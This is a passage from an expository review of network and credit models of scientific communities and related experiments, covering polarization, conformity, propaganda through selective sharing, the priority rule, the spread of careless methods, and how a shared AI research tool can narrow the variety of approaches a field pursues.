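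Preserving diversity is also not enough to recommend an arrangement. In models by Jingyi Wu, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results, and the marginalised group reaches the truth more often because it learns from everyone's results while the dominant group spends longer on mistaken options. No one would propose this as a policy, and a funder can keep neglected theories alive with less harm by reserving a small share of its budget for them, or by drawing lots among applications when reviewers disagree. Everyone can then still read everyone else's results. Competition for credit may also spread scientists across several theories. In medicine, ethics limits how far diversity can be preserved, because doctors should not enrol patients in a trial of a treatment that nearly everyone has good reason to think is inferior.

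### Distrust of those who disagree

If disagreement lasts too long, the community loses the benefit of having found the truth, because part of it never accepts the answer. This rarely happens in Zollman's model, because everyone takes everyone else's results at face value. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) changes that one assumption. The scientists in its model share honest results and want the same thing, but they trust a colleague less the more their credences differ, because they assume that a colleague who seems to have reached the wrong conclusion is probably not a careful researcher.

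To represent partial trust they use Jeffrey's rule, an extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. The scientist works out what her credence would be if the report were true and what it would be if it were false, and averages the two:

new credence = (credence if true) × (trust) + (credence if false) × (1 − trust)

Suppose the new treatment works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. A believer with credence 0.6 tries it on 10 patients and has 7 successes, which raises his credence to 0.88. A sceptic with credence 0.2 hears about this. If she trusted him completely, her credence would rise to 0.56 and she would begin to test the treatment herself. But suppose that trust falls as the distance between them grows, and that she ignores anyone more than 0.5 away. She is 0.4 away from the believer, which gives her a trust of about 0.26 in his report:

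0.56 × 0.26 + 0.17 × 0.74 ≈ 0.27

Her belief has moved toward the truth, but his has moved further, and they are now 0.61 apart. She will ignore whatever he finds next, and she isn't testing the treatment herself, so she can't learn that she is wrong. A sceptic who started at 0.3 would have risen to 0.45 and stayed close enough to him to keep learning from his results.

Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40 percent of simulated communities agreed on the truth, 10 percent agreed on the wrong theory and 50 percent split permanently. They warn against taking the exact figures seriously, because the figures depend on which settings are included. The finding that distrust can split a community is more reliable. Communities split even though everyone saw everyone's results, so better access to information would not have helped. A split is permanent only if scientists completely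 ignore colleagues whose beliefs are far enough from their own. If every colleague retains a little influence, the community eventually agrees, but in the simulations this took two to three times as long on average as it did without distrust. The outcome is worse if scientists treat a distrusted colleague's report as a reason to believe the opposite.

O'Connor and Weatherall's real-world example is chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe that the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help, but most others believe neither claim. Both sides treat patients and read the same journals, but the majority discounts the minority's evidence as the work of quacks, while the minority discounts the majority's as influenced by industry. The model shows that such a split can arise without bias or dishonesty, but not that this one did. O'Connor and Weatherall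 suggest asking researchers whom neither side distrusts to review the evidence.

Trusting everyone would also be risky, because a community does better if its members can learn to ignore someone who produces biased results. O'Connor and Weatherall propose judging a source by whether its results keep differing from most other people's, rather than by whether its conclusions differ from one's own. This is harder, and it could also lead people to dismiss an honest researcher who uses an unusual but correct method.

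### Pressure to conform

People can also learn the truth and fail to act on it. In the 1720s Lady Mary Wortley Montagu tried to introduce England to variolation, a Turkish practice that protected people from smallpox by giving them a mild case of it. Her doctor, Charles Maitland, had seen it work on her son in Turkey but was still reluctant to perform it in front of other English doctors.

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, add this kind of reluctance to the bandit model. When a doctor compares two treatments, she adds an amount k to each treatment's expected success rate for every colleague who uses it, and subtracts k for every colleague who uses the other. Suppose her five colleagues all use the old treatment, and she believes it works 50 percent of the time and the new one 55 percent. She then compares 0.50 + 5k with 0.55 − 5k, so she will use the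 new treatment only if k is below 0.005.

Conformity does harm by stopping the flow of evidence. A doctor who privately favours the new treatment but doesn't use it produces no results for her colleagues to learn from. In one of Weatherall and O'Connor's examples, two close-knit groups are connected by a single link. One group uses the better treatment, and the doctor at the other end of the link learns from its results that the treatment works. But she conforms to her own group and doesn't use it, so the group's other members never learn that it works.

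In random networks of ten doctors, all of them ended up using the better of two treatments 96 percent of the time when k, the strength of the pressure to conform, was 0.0005. When k was 0.1, they did so 55 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. With k at 0.5, groups settled on the best of three options 34 percent of the time, the best of four 25 percent of the time, and the best of five 19 percent of the time, about the same as choosing at random. Without pressure to conform, groups with five options found the best one more than 88 percent of the time.

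The result looks like an information cascade, but in a cascade people copy because they infer something from earlier choices, so a new public finding can break it. Here people copy to fit in, and they may already know the finding. They need a reason to act on it that outweighs their wish to fit in, and in the simulations conformity did less harm when the better treatment was much better. This may be why variolation spread after Princess Caroline had her daughters treated in 1722. Smallpox was then spreading through London, and following the princess's example had also become respectable. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that they can't know how far conformity explains the doctors' behaviour in such cases.

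### Real studies, selectively shared

People often need findings that others produce. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models policy makers who run no tests. They start out sceptical and learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who wants them to believe the wrong theory. The propagandist passes on real studies by the scientists, but only those that happen to favour the worse treatment. The model represents part of what the American tobacco industry did from 1954, when a committee it had set up sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

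Suppose, for example, that 20 scientists each test the better treatment on 10 patients, and it works 55 percent of the time. On average, a study will have one more success than failures. By chance, though, about five of the 20 studies will have more failures than successes, with about 16 surplus failures between them. A policy maker who hears from ten of the scientists gets about 10 surplus successes from them and 16 surplus failures from the propagandist. Her credence that the treatment is better will tend to fall each round, while the scientists, who see all the studies, become certain that it is. She would have to hear from 16 of the 20 scientists before the evidence reaching her favoured the better treatment.

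Part of her trouble is that some studies reach her twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If she counted each study only once, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulations with and without this double counting and found that removing it weakened the propagandist but did not make him harmless.

Small studies help a propagandist most, because they are more often misleading. For the same total number of patients, policy makers had better beliefs when scientists ran a few large studies than when they ran many small ones. Adding scientists can make those beliefs worse if each policy maker still listens to the same number of them, since the extra scientists only produce more misleading results for the propagandist to use. A propagandist who pays for his own research should also split it into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 patients,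 he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures.

Journalists can cause some of the same harm without meaning to. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who presents one study for each side in every round, policy makers took longer to accept the better theory.

These results complicate the case for transient diversity. When evidence is weak and the propagandist has the advantage, a long debate among scientists gives him more time and material. By prolonging debate, a sparse network may then make scientists more accurate but policy makers less accurate.

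Historians have documented from the industry's own papers that tobacco companies followed this strategy, but it is hard to tell how much it delayed regulation, because smoking was popular and the industry also gave money to politicians. According to the model, the strategy could have worked even on people who correctly weighed every study they saw, because they did not suspect that someone had selected the studies. A policy maker who knew about the selection could discount what the propagandist sends her, or ask how many studies there were in total.

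### Telling others which theory one favours

In the bandit models, a theory is just a success rate, and its supporters share their results in full. Real theories make predictions about many things, and scientists often pass on conclusions instead of data. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, built a model in which these differences matter. Each "pluralist" agent considers two rival theories. She has beliefs about what each theory predicts and, separately, a degree of support for one over the other. She can tell other agents either her predictions or her degree of support. "Monist" agents see the same evidence but have only a single set of estimates.

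The theories are simplified versions of two eighteenth-century accounts of burning. In the older account, a burning substance loses weight because it releases something called phlogiston, while in the newer one it gains weight because it takes in oxygen. In each round the agents measure how much a substance burns, how much gas it takes up and how its weight changes. They then shift their support towards the theory that better predicted the measurements.

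In one simulation, 24 agents first saw evidence of weight loss, and nearly all came to favour phlogiston. The evidence then changed to weight gain, which four agents saw clearly and the other 20 saw only faintly. When agents shared which theory they favoured, the 20 came to support oxygen almost completely. When they shared only predictions, the 20 did not reach that level of support within the 600 rounds, and they moved towards oxygen more slowly than agents who did not communicate, though their predictions improved modestly. Sharing both worked best, with a quicker change of theory and better predictions.

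The explanation is that a prediction is conditional. An agent can learn what the oxygen theory implies about weight without learning whether to believe the theory. A second experiment gave the same result when agents divided the labour. Eight agents measured only gas and eight only weight, in a world where the oxygen theory was right. Both theories predict that burning takes up gas, so the gas group had little evidence to distinguish them. When the groups shared only predictions, the gas group settled on phlogiston and the weight group on oxygen. When they also shared their support for the theories, both favoured oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues raise a similar concern that language models used in research might summarise what rival theories predict without tracking which of them the evidence supports.

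Hallgren and colleagues answer no to the question in their title, because monist agents cannot represent the difference between improving an estimate and changing a theory. This argument is about what a model can describe, and they acknowledge that their simulations do not show that pluralist communities discover more. The agents are given both theories at the start, remain aware of both throughout, and don't choose their own experiments. The experiments also favour sharing support, since the four agents with the clearest evidence were right. If those four had been misled, the other 20 would have had little evidence of their own to help them resist.

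## Theory: how credit divides research effort

In the bandit models, scientists stop testing a theory as soon as it looks slightly worse than its rival, so a community that wants both tested has to rely on slow communication or stubborn members. Ambition may also keep scientists working on both. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should spread its members across rival theories or methods, and whether people who want fame might do this better than people who want only the truth. One of his examples is continental drift, which in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to face physical objections that could not be overcome. Even if most geologists were right to reject it on the evidence they had, Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing it.

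One reply is that a scientist can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher accepts the distinction but doubts that it solves the problem. Someone who only wants to hold true beliefs herself has no reason to work on the theory that is more likely to be false, unless she considers what her colleagues are doing.

### Ten scientists and two methods

Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Suppose there are ten of them, and that n people using a method give it the following chance of success:

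X-rays: 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.3n))

Models: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.3n))

Each extra person adds less than the one before, and no number of people can raise the chance above 50 percent for X-rays or 30 percent for models. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. He also assumes that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it.

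| Using X-rays | Building models | Community's chance of success | Each X-ray chemist's chance of the prize | Each model builder's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 47.5% | 4.8% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 54.4% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 59.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 61.7% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 62.7% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.1% | 7.8% | 4.7% |

The best split for the community is six and four, but the chemists will not reach that split if each wants to be using the method that finds the answer. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 47.5 percent chance of using the successful method. Anyone who left to build models alone would have a chance of only 7.8 percent, so all ten stay with X-rays.

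Chemists who want the prize behave differently. If all ten work on X-rays, each has a 4.8 percent chance of winning, and the first to leave raises hers to 7.8 percent. Others follow until the split is seven and three, where nobody gains by moving. The community's chance of success is then 61.7 percent, one point below the best possible. The chemists stop short of the best split because each considers her own chance of winning, not how much she adds to the community's chance. The seventh X-ray chemist has a 6.3 percent chance of the prize but raises the community's chance by only 2.1 points, because the rest of her chance comes from reducing her colleagues' chances.

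Ambition divides researchers less well when a method needs a critical mass of them. In Kitcher's second formula, adding researchers to a method raises its chance of success slowly at first, then quickly, then not at all. Suppose each method needs four people to reach its full potential. With all ten chemists on X-rays, each has a 5 percent chance of the prize, while one who switched methods alone would have a 4.7 percent chance. Nobody switches, so the community's chance of success stays at 50 percent, when a split of six and four would raise it to 80 percent. If two switched together, each would have a 7.5 percent chance, and two more would then gain by joining them. Kitcher concludes that a community can be more flexible if laboratory heads can move whole teams from one method to another.

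Real scientists do not know these probabilities. Kitcher regards the numbers as idealised versions of rough judgments that scientists do make, such as that too many people are using a method. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to his assumption of diminishing returns. In their model, researchers have to catch up with the leaders before they can add anything new. Even if everyone always knows who is ahead, a large community has to become four times as large to advance twice as fast.

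### Rewarding whoever is first

The priority rule is the custom of giving all or most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In Kitcher's example, this rule gives chemists their reason to leave a crowded method. If everyone on the successful method received full credit, each chemist would compare 47.5 percent with 7.8 percent, as the truth-seekers do, and all ten would use X-rays.

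In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens uses this idea to explain the priority rule itself. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to direct effort to where it benefits society most. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little, so a reward for coming second would attract people to work that society does not need. This also explains why the rule is so harsh on someone who was only a week behind.

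The rule does not produce exactly the best split. Suppose the two methods succeed or fail independently, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to do so first. The best split is still six and four, which gives a 53.9 percent chance that at least one method works. But model builders sometimes lose the prize to the X-ray group even when their own method succeeds. This discourages chemists from building models, so the split settles at eight and two, with a 52.8 percent chance of success. That is well above the 47.5 percent chance if they all used X-rays.

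A greater weakness is Kitcher's assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence of the rule depends on findings being replicable, which research on science gives reason to doubt. If a false finding can win the prize, the rule rewards haste. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes a simulation of scientists racing for priority, and quotes one of the researchers on the temptation to cut corners when only the first to finish succeeds. The journal eLife and the PLOS journals now offer "scoop protection", which lets scientists publish a finding for some time after someone else has published the same one. This reduces the pressure to hurry but also weakens the reason to avoid crowded topics, and if the protection were complete, Kitcher's chemists would all return to X-rays.

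Racing for credit might also make scientists secretive, since a partial result can help a rival finish first. Strevens thought that scientists would agree to a rule requiring everyone to share, but that each would do better by breaking it. Heesen uses a game-theoretic model in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* to argue that credit-seekers will often share voluntarily, because publishing a partial result secures the credit for it. If so, Merton's norm of "communism" can often survive without enforcement, though not always.

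### How careless methods spread

Universities and funders seldom wait to see who was right. They often count papers, and Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled what this does to research methods over many academic generations. Each of 100 labs tests hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. Labs differ in effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. If every lab detects 80 percent of true hypotheses, the formulas are:

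false-positive rate = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × effort)

studies per period = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

Over 100 periods, two labs would on average produce the following:

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 75 | 15 |
| Studies | 63 | 76 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| True findings published | 5 | 6 |
| False findings published | 3 | 14 |

The careless lab publishes two and a half times as many papers. It also publishes slightly more true findings, but readers cannot tell them from the false ones.

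In each period of the simulation, one of the older labs closes. The most successful of ten randomly chosen labs then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Over time, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature. No lab in the model cheats or changes its methods to get ahead. Labs that happen to use quicker methods publish more and found more new labs, so appeals to individual honesty would not stop the decline.

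Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists, in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect small effects was 24 percent and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite a well-known paper's warning about the problem in 1962. This fits the model, but it would also fit scientists deliberately choosing cheap studies, and Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

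They then tested whether replication would help. In the simulation, a failed replication lowered the original lab's score by 100 times what the finding had added. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still declined, though more slowly. Some careless labs escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores of all, which mattered because only a few top-scoring labs went on to start new ones.

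*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent attempt to rebuild the model from its published description. The attempt revealed a coding error in the original runs where labs could change how often they replicated. With the error corrected, nearly all studies become replications for a time, because replications are publishable whatever they find. But these replications are careless, and labs return to careless new research once effort is low enough, so the original conclusion still holds.

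The decline depends on effort having only one benefit. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models labs that can also use effort to choose better hypotheses, for instance by developing theory. Careful methods survived without any replication when effort could raise the share of true hypotheses from 1 percent towards 25 percent, but careless methods took over when every lab had 25 percent from the start. In the first case, a careful lab that cuts corners picks worse hypotheses but still tests them fairly strictly, so it publishes less. But carelessness is also stable in this model, so a field that has already become careless will not recover by itself. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) proposes that funders instead weaken the link between a lab's output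 and its survival, partly by drawing lots among applications that meet a standard of rigour.

### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's chemists know both methods from the start, but scientists usually have to discover which approaches exist. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents this as a search across an unknown landscape. Each point is a research approach, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would learn by using it. Some scientists ignore what others have done, "followers" move towards approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. In the simulations, communities of followers did worse than scientists who ignored others' work, and communities of mavericks did far better than either. Mavericks also made followers more productive in mixed communities.

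Later work undermined most of these conclusions as general advice. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors behind them and showed that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduced the original results in another programming language, so the original program did what its designers intended, but small changes to the agents' rules changed the results considerably.

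Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected instead that if mavericks always do best, a community should consist only of mavericks, and there is no labour to divide. She attributed the mavericks' consistent advantage to implausible modelling choices. In her own model, a mixture of explorers and scientists who follow up the explorers' discoveries can do better. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that mixing strategies helps only when the problem is hard enough.

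Credit may not produce the right number of mavericks either. In Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, scientists trade off a project's impact against its speed and chance of success. Those who do this to maximise credit do not form especially effective communities.

Landscapes with many peaks are harder to search. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) models an approach as 20 yes-or-no choices, which allows over a million combinations. The value of each choice depends on some of the others, so a scientist who changes one at a time can get stuck on a minor peak. Wu compared communities whose members copy the best approach among their neighbours with communities whose members copy a random one that is better than their own. Copying the best was quicker, but copying any better approach usually led to a higher peak, which is another benefit of transient diversity. In mixed communities, those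 who copied the best did better early on and ended up with the same solution as everyone else. The others therefore need another reason to keep exploring, such as credit for working where few people do.

### When everyone asks the same AI

An AI tool used across a field could have the same effect as copying the best. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (August 2026), Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin used this kind of landscape to find out when that matters. An epistemic monoculture is a community whose members use the same methods, tools or assumptions, so that their errors coincide. Counting the topics of published papers can show whether science has narrowed, but separating harmful narrowing from useful agreement requires something like a model.

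In the main simulations, 100 agents, each standing for a research team, make 20 yes-or-no decisions. AI can advise on the ten computational decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. Each agent has the expertise to explore some of the 20 decisions. In each round, it has a 10 percent chance of copying its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it either changes a randomly chosen decision within its expertise or asks the AI, and it keeps a change only if the result is better.

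The basic AI gives everyone the same answer. That answer covers the computational half of the best-performing agent's approach but leaves out the other half. For example, a prediction method that suits a team testing drugs in mice may be wrong for a team with different animals or patients.

This AI reduced the variety of approaches by 25 percent on average. Whether that did harm depended mainly on how far the two halves of the problem could be solved separately, which Fazelpour and colleagues measure on a scale where 0.5 is thoroughly mixed and 1 is independent. At 0.8 or above, communities that used the AI in moderation ended up with better approaches than communities without it. At 0.7 or below, moderate use gained them almost nothing, and heavy use did harm. Early gains were large whether each agent could explore 5 decisions or 15, but with 15 they often turned into losses, because the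 AI had fewer gaps to fill and the community had more variety to lose.

There were two causes. When the advice was useful, agents adopted it and settled on a minor peak too soon. When it did not fit their circumstances, they rejected it but lost a round they could have used to explore.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an AI that recommends the computational choices of an agent picked at random from the top tenth. This kept the benefits at higher rates of use when the halves were independent, but did not help when they were closely connected, since the advice still did not depend on the user's circumstances. The second was an AI that looks at the user's whole approach and recommends the one computational change that would improve it most. This helped across a much wider range of problems, and light use left variety unchanged or slightly higher. In a further test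 that supported the explanation, an AI that copied another agent's entire computational half, but chose the one that best fitted the user, also did much better than the basic AI.

Personalised advice worked even better when agents concentrated their own exploration on decisions the AI could not help with. For a laboratory adopting the tool, this would mean moving people and training towards work it cannot help with. Heavy use reduced the benefits of every kind of AI, so limiting queries might also help.

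The model's assumptions favour personalised AI. The AI knows everything about the user's approach and perfectly predicts the effect of each change, although a version that sometimes gave random advice performed only slightly worse. In practice, much of what a research team knows is unwritten. A tool fitted to its user may also reinforce her existing beliefs, but the agents in this model have no such beliefs. They also see at once whether advice is good, so they lose one round to bad advice, whereas real scientists may find out years later, after building on it.

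The simulation also leaves out credit, so an agent gains nothing by being first or by working where few others do. Such rewards might restore some of the lost variety, for the same reason that Kitcher's chemists leave a crowded method. They might also reduce variety further, if scientists rushing to publish all turn to the same tool because it gives quick results.

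## Experiments: who should see whose answers

A modeller who simulates a community has to assume how its members respond to what they see, and whether the community does better with many links or few depends on that assumption. In an experiment, the responses come from real people, and the researcher decides only who sees whose answers. In most of the experiments below, participants could not discuss the task, but they saw other people's guesses or solutions, usually on a screen and without names, and could then change their own.

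### Estimating a number

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. On two questions they saw nobody else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw every answer. They were paid for accurate answers but not for agreeing with each other.

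When students saw other students' answers, their own answers became more similar, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The range of answers often narrowed so much that the correct answer, which had been near the middle, ended up closer to the edge. The students also became more confident. A government that consulted such a group would hear similar, confident answers and could easily mistake them for independent agreement.

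The students' individual answers did become more accurate on average. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance of the answers falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. Farrell's reanalysis of the data confirmed that it had.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a larger experiment, which Becker published with Brackbill and Centola in 2017. Its 1,360 participants estimated things such as the number of sweets in a jar. Most were in networks of 40, where they guessed alone, saw the average guess of their neighbours, and revised their own guess twice. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours. In centralised networks, one randomly chosen person, the hub, had far more neighbours than the rest. A control group of 320 people revised their guesses without seeing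 anyone else's.

In the decentralised networks the spread of guesses shrank by 43 percent, but this time the group's estimate improved. The error of the mean guess fell by 10 percent and that of the median by 12 percent. The average person's error fell by 23 percent, compared with 3 percent in the control group, whose mean and median did not change significantly.

The mean improved because people with good first guesses changed them less. Suppose the truth is 100, Ruth guesses 100 and Sam guesses 60, so their mean is 80. If Ruth moves a quarter of the way towards Sam's guess and he moves three quarters of the way towards hers, both end at 90. In DeGroot's model, people with equal influence settle on the average they started with, here 80, so plain averaging cannot improve the mean.

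In the centralised networks, the result depended on the hub's first guess. When it pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43 percent, and when it pulled the other way, the error rose by 19 percent. Even an inaccurate hub could help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a hub who guesses 120 pulls the group in the right direction. Over all the questions, the centralised networks did not reliably become more accurate. Becker chose the hubs at random, so a group that gave this position to someone with a good record might do better.

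Unequal influence explains the difference between Becker's two kinds of network, but not why the Zurich groups failed to improve, because nobody in those groups had a privileged position. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size. The collective error in Zurich did fall slightly. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a few enormous guesses, which raised the average that students saw. Most of the other students had guessed too low, and the higher average led them to raise their guesses.

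Such guesses can also make equal influence harmful. The average first guess for the number of murders was 838, while the median was 170 and the true figure was 198. If all the students had had equal influence and kept averaging their guesses, they would have ended up near 838. They would have done better by following any one student who guessed 170 or less, and at least half of them did. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first guesses are distributed. By contrast, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) treats centralisation as the key network property for estimates.

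The gain in Becker's networks also required the people who held firm to be the accurate ones. That condition fails on trick questions, which suggest one compelling but wrong answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that groups easily went wrong on such questions, and that people who had admitted being unsure learned more from others than people who had confidently answered wrong.

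### Searching for a better solution

When people search for a solution, early agreement also narrows the search, because those who adopt the same solution stop looking elsewhere. Brackbill and Centola tested this in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) with 180 people trained in statistics. Participants built models to predict, for example, a large company's weekly sales, and earned up to $10 depending on their models' accuracy. They could include or leave out each of 14 variables, which made 16,384 models possible. How much each variable improved a model depended on the others, so participants could get stuck on minor peaks, as in Wu's simulations.

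In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting models. Seven trials had groups of 10 and one had groups of 20. One group formed an efficient network, in which information passes between any two members in few steps. In this case, every member was linked to every other. The other group formed a circle, in which each person saw only the two people on either side. To give both groups the same amount to read, the software showed members of the efficient network only the four best models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy a model she could see. If her change made the model worse, the software restored the old one.

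After the first round, the average model in the efficient networks was 69 percent better than in the circles, because 64 percent of the efficient networks' members had immediately copied the best model available. That left them with little variety, and by the end the best model in the circles was better than the best in the efficient networks in all eight trials, by 20 percent on average. The circles found the best possible model in four trials and the efficient networks in none. If the type of network made no difference, one type would win all eight trials less than 1 percent of the time.

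Both groups spent the same share of their rounds exploring, but people in the slower-communicating circles explored from more varied starting points and so found 36 percent more distinct models. Good models still spread eventually, and on average 84 percent of the people in a circle finished with a better model than anyone in the matching efficient network. This is transient diversity among real people. It resembles the Zollman effect, except that copying kept people from exploring here, whereas discouraging results did so in Zollman's model.

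The rules of the competition made this outcome more likely. A leader board drew attention to the best scores, nobody could keep a worse model for a while to see where it led, and participants could share models but not ideas. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to match a 2007 simulation by Lazer and Friedman, in which inefficient networks also did better, and they note that studies with other rules have given conflicting results.

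In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) had found the opposite in 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Participants searched a map with one main peak hidden among random bumps, and each could see what three others were doing. Groups in efficient networks did better and explored more.

Derex and Boyd's results favoured partial separation. In their experiment, described in *Collective minds* (Momennejad 2022), groups of six tried to discover three levels of chemical compounds in a computer game. Some groups worked together throughout, while others worked as three pairs and exchanged members twice. The groups that split into pairs got further. The pairs could make different discoveries, which people could then combine after the exchanges, as in the potion-making simulations that Smaldino and colleagues reviewed. Too little contact also does harm, because people cannot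 combine discoveries they never share.

Differences between the problems may explain part of the conflict. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) found that in number-guessing games, networks with local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-distance links did better on problems that needed less.

### Copying the best or the majority

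*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) showed that both results can occur on the same problem, depending on whom people copy. In its simulations, 100 agents search a landscape with many peaks. Each agent looks at a few of its contacts and considers either the best solution among them or the most common one. If that solution is better than its own, the agent adopts it. Otherwise, the agent tries a small change to its current one.

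Suppose an agent's solution scores 7. Two of its contacts share a solution that scores 6, and a third has one that scores 9. If the agent copies the best solution among its contacts, it switches to the one that scores 9. If it copies the majority, it compares its own solution with the one that scores 6, keeps its own and continues exploring. Agents that copy the majority therefore don't consider a good solution until several others have adopted it, which leaves time for other solutions to appear.

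When the agents copied the best performer, they did better in inefficient networks, because this strategy spreads solutions so fast that a slow network is needed to preserve variety. Copying the majority spreads solutions more slowly, so agents that did this benefited from an efficient network. On hard problems, agents that followed the majority of just three contacts did best in the long run, whatever the network. On problems with a single peak, copying the best performer was quickest.

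This explanation fits the experiments reasonably well. Brackbill and Centola's participants saw a leader board, while Mason and Watts's participants were especially likely to copy a solution that two or all three of their contacts had. But Barkoczi and Galesic proposed the explanation after the experiments were done, and they acknowledge that they do not know exactly which strategies the participants used. A direct test would randomly assign people to copy either the best solution or the majority's, in both kinds of network.

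*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) suggests another reason for the conflict, which is that people often do more than copy when they communicate. Each of the 16 agents in its model has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some solutions that others miss. An agent that copies moves to its best neighbour's solution. An agent that collaborates starts from its own solution and learns what improvements its neighbours can see from there. When agents only copied, they did better in a line, where each had at most two neighbours, than in a complete network. When they only collaborated, they did better in the complete network, because each agent could draw on everyone's skills.

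On hard problems, agents that only copied found a worse best solution than the same agents working alone. Collaboration improved the best solution but left weaker agents behind, because nobody copied the leaders. Agents in a complete network, where each is linked to every other, avoided both drawbacks by collaborating first and copying later, since a single round of copying then gave everyone the best solution. A laboratory could imitate this by having its teams advise one another on their separate approaches and choosing a common approach only once progress slows.

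The model makes collaboration look easy by assuming that advice takes no effort, that every skill is equally useful, and that an agent can consult all its neighbours at once. The benefit shrank when agents could consult only a limited number of neighbours at a time. Akçakır and colleagues call for an experiment in which people can only copy, to see whether slower communication then works better. Brackbill and Centola's competition was close to this, and slower communication did work better. But it does not test the claim about collaboration, because that requires participants who can exchange ideas. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* describes an experiment with 1,620 people who could send each other messages, and there centralised networks helped.

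### Guessing in turn

In the estimation experiments, everyone gave an answer before seeing anyone else's. Outside the laboratory, people often form a first opinion after hearing from others, who have themselves heard from others. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) recruited 1,040 online workers to guess, one after another in sequences of 40, which of two equally likely states a computer had chosen. Each player had a private clue that alone would make her right 69 percent of the time. She also had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess in 130 sparse sequences, and a 75 percent chance in 130 dense ones.

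The last eight players were right about 78 percent of the time in the sparse sequences and 73 percent in the dense ones. Players in the dense sequences saw three times as many guesses but gained half as much accuracy from them. Perfectly rational players that late in a dense sequence would have been right at least 96.8 percent of the time.

Dasaratha and He's explanation is that people treat each guess as separate evidence. If Ann guesses left, and Bob and Carol see her guess and follow it, Dan sees three guesses for left, although they may contain little more evidence than Ann's clue. With more links, players count the early guesses more times. Dense links did help players near the start, and over all 40 positions there was no significant difference.

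A variant of the experiment supports this explanation. The first 32 players saw only their own clues, so their guesses were independent. The last eight players were right 72.5 percent of the time with dense links and 68.2 percent with sparse ones, so more links now helped. Both figures are still poor. With sparse links, a player saw about eight independent guesses on average. If each guess was right 69 percent of the time, the majority of those eight and her own would be right nearly 90 percent of the time. But these players did no better than if they had ignored everyone else. It seems that people can give others' guesses too little weight overall and still fail to notice when those guesses repeat each other.

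### Ignoring people who know more

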